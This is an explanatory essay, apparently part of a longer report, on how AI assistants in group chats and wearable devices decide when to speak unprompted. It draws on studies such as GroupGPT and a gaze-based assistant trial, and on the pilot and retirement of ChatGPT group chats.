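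Each group held three conversations of about 15 minutes, one without suggestions, one with a basic version of the assistant and one with a version that learned from the wearer's gaze. A language model decided whether to show a suggestion, and showed one about 88% of the time in the basic version and 90% in the other. It usually showed none when somebody else was speaking or the wearer had just made a full contribution.

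Wearers disagreed about the frequency of suggestions. One complained that they changed too often, while another worried when none came. This disagreement is easy to handle when help is private, because the assistant can use a separate threshold for each person.

The other members couldn't see the suggestions, and most said they could barely tell the difference. But some found the wearer less genuine, or said that the wearer changed the subject abruptly or seemed to be giving a speech. *Exploring Needs and Design Opportunities for Proactive Information Support* (Zhou, Rivera Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial with ten people, in which a member felt that the wearer had cut in while the others were chatting casually. A private message therefore leaves the others undisturbed only if it doesn't affect what the recipient says to them.

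The effect on the others can also be good. Zhou and colleagues measured how unequally members shared the speaking time by taking the standard deviation of their shares. Averaged over the six groups, it was 17.5 percentage points without suggestions, 17.7 with the basic version and 6.1 with the version that learned from gaze, which had the lowest figure in every group. Six groups is a small sample, and more equal speaking time doesn't necessarily make a conversation better, but the result suggests that the assistant changed the experience of people who never read its messages.

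The assistant estimated how useful a suggestion was by dividing the time the wearer spent looking at it by the time it should take to read. But in the earlier trial, one wearer felt she had to look at the text even when she was saying something else. An assistant that learns from gaze could treat such looks as evidence that a suggestion was useful, much as a coding tool can treat an accepted suggestion as a helpful one.

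### Labels that favour speaking

When nobody asks the members of a group what they want, whoever labels the data decides how bad an unwanted message is. In *GroupGPT*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge from the latest messages in a chat whether an assistant should speak. A larger model then writes the reply. Their dataset, MUIR, contains 2,500 excerpts from nearly 50 real group chats. GPT-4o marked where an assistant should offer emotional support, make a suggestion, correct a fact, add background or calm a conflict, and three people checked and corrected its labels on the 500 excerpts used for testing.

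Shen and colleagues deliberately favoured too many interventions over too few, and planned to hold back some of those interventions when the larger model wrote the reply. In terms of Horvitz's threshold, they treated missed help as worse than an unwanted message. If missed help were three times as bad, the assistant should speak whenever the probability that help is wanted exceeds 25%.

GPT-4o matched the labels on whether to speak 58.0% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing (59.3%). Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73.7%, the best small model trained on the dataset 83.4%, and human evaluators 86.4%. Shen and colleagues attribute the large models' low scores to caution. If the random guesses were spread evenly over silence and the five kinds of help, about 64% of the test excerpts were labelled as calling for a message, so an assistant that always spoke would score higher than GPT-4o.

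In GroupGPT's test, large models held back too much, while in PITCH they spoke too soon. These results don't strictly conflict, because the models in GroupGPT are older and those in PITCH already had a useful message to deliver. The source of the labels also matters. PITCH's labels came from people who had taken part in the chats, while MUIR's came from a model and annotators who leaned towards speaking. A developer who trains an assistant on MUIR therefore also trains it to prefer speaking, though no group chose that preference.

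Users seemed to like GroupGPT. Thirty people discussed topics such as sport and gaming with it, first in groups of five and then all together in one channel. In a questionnaire afterwards, 64% said it had joined the conversation at just the right moments, and 9% felt some discomfort. In a further trial, people rated its timing at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.11 for a version without the trained judge. Each version talked with a different group of six, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The trial also didn't include a version trained on more reserved labels, so it can't show whether the preference for speaking helped.

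### What makers have told their users

On November 13, 2025, OpenAI began a public pilot of group chats with ChatGPT in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan (*Introducing group chats in ChatGPT*, 2025). People could invite up to 20 others through a link. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT decided from the context "when to respond and when to stay quiet", though members could always get a reply by mentioning it. OpenAI didn't explain how ChatGPT weighed the context or how often it misjudged when to speak.

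Some design choices in ChatGPT's group chats affect the calculation of whether it should speak. ChatGPT could react with an emoji, which takes far less attention than a message. Each group could write its own instructions, so members could in principle have agreed on a rule for when it should speak, though OpenAI's examples concerned background information, tone and personality. Each reply counted towards the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was answering, so if it answered Ben without being asked, it could use part of his allowance on something he hadn't wanted.

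On November 20, OpenAI cited positive early feedback and announced that it would extend group chats to logged-in users worldwide. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported during the pilot that most users so far preferred talking to AI one-on-one.

The experiment lasted less than eight months. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since July 9, 2026. Existing chats are read-only in the UK, and members elsewhere can keep writing for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on. OpenAI said it wanted to simplify the product and still intends to make ChatGPT more collaborative. It didn't mention unwanted replies, so the closure is poor evidence on whether people welcomed the assistant's replies.

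Shen and colleagues name other assistants that companies have put into group chats, including ByteDance's agents in TikTok and Tencent's assistant in its Yuanbao app. They also name OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can add to groups on WhatsApp or Telegram. They don't describe when these assistants speak unprompted, but they note that most group bots, such as those on Discord, respond to fixed commands. Zhou and colleagues describe Microsoft's Copilot in Teams and Zoom's AI Companion as tools that people ask for information during a meeting. An assistant that waits for a request doesn't have to guess when the group would welcome a message, but it also can't correct a mistake that nobody in the group has noticed.
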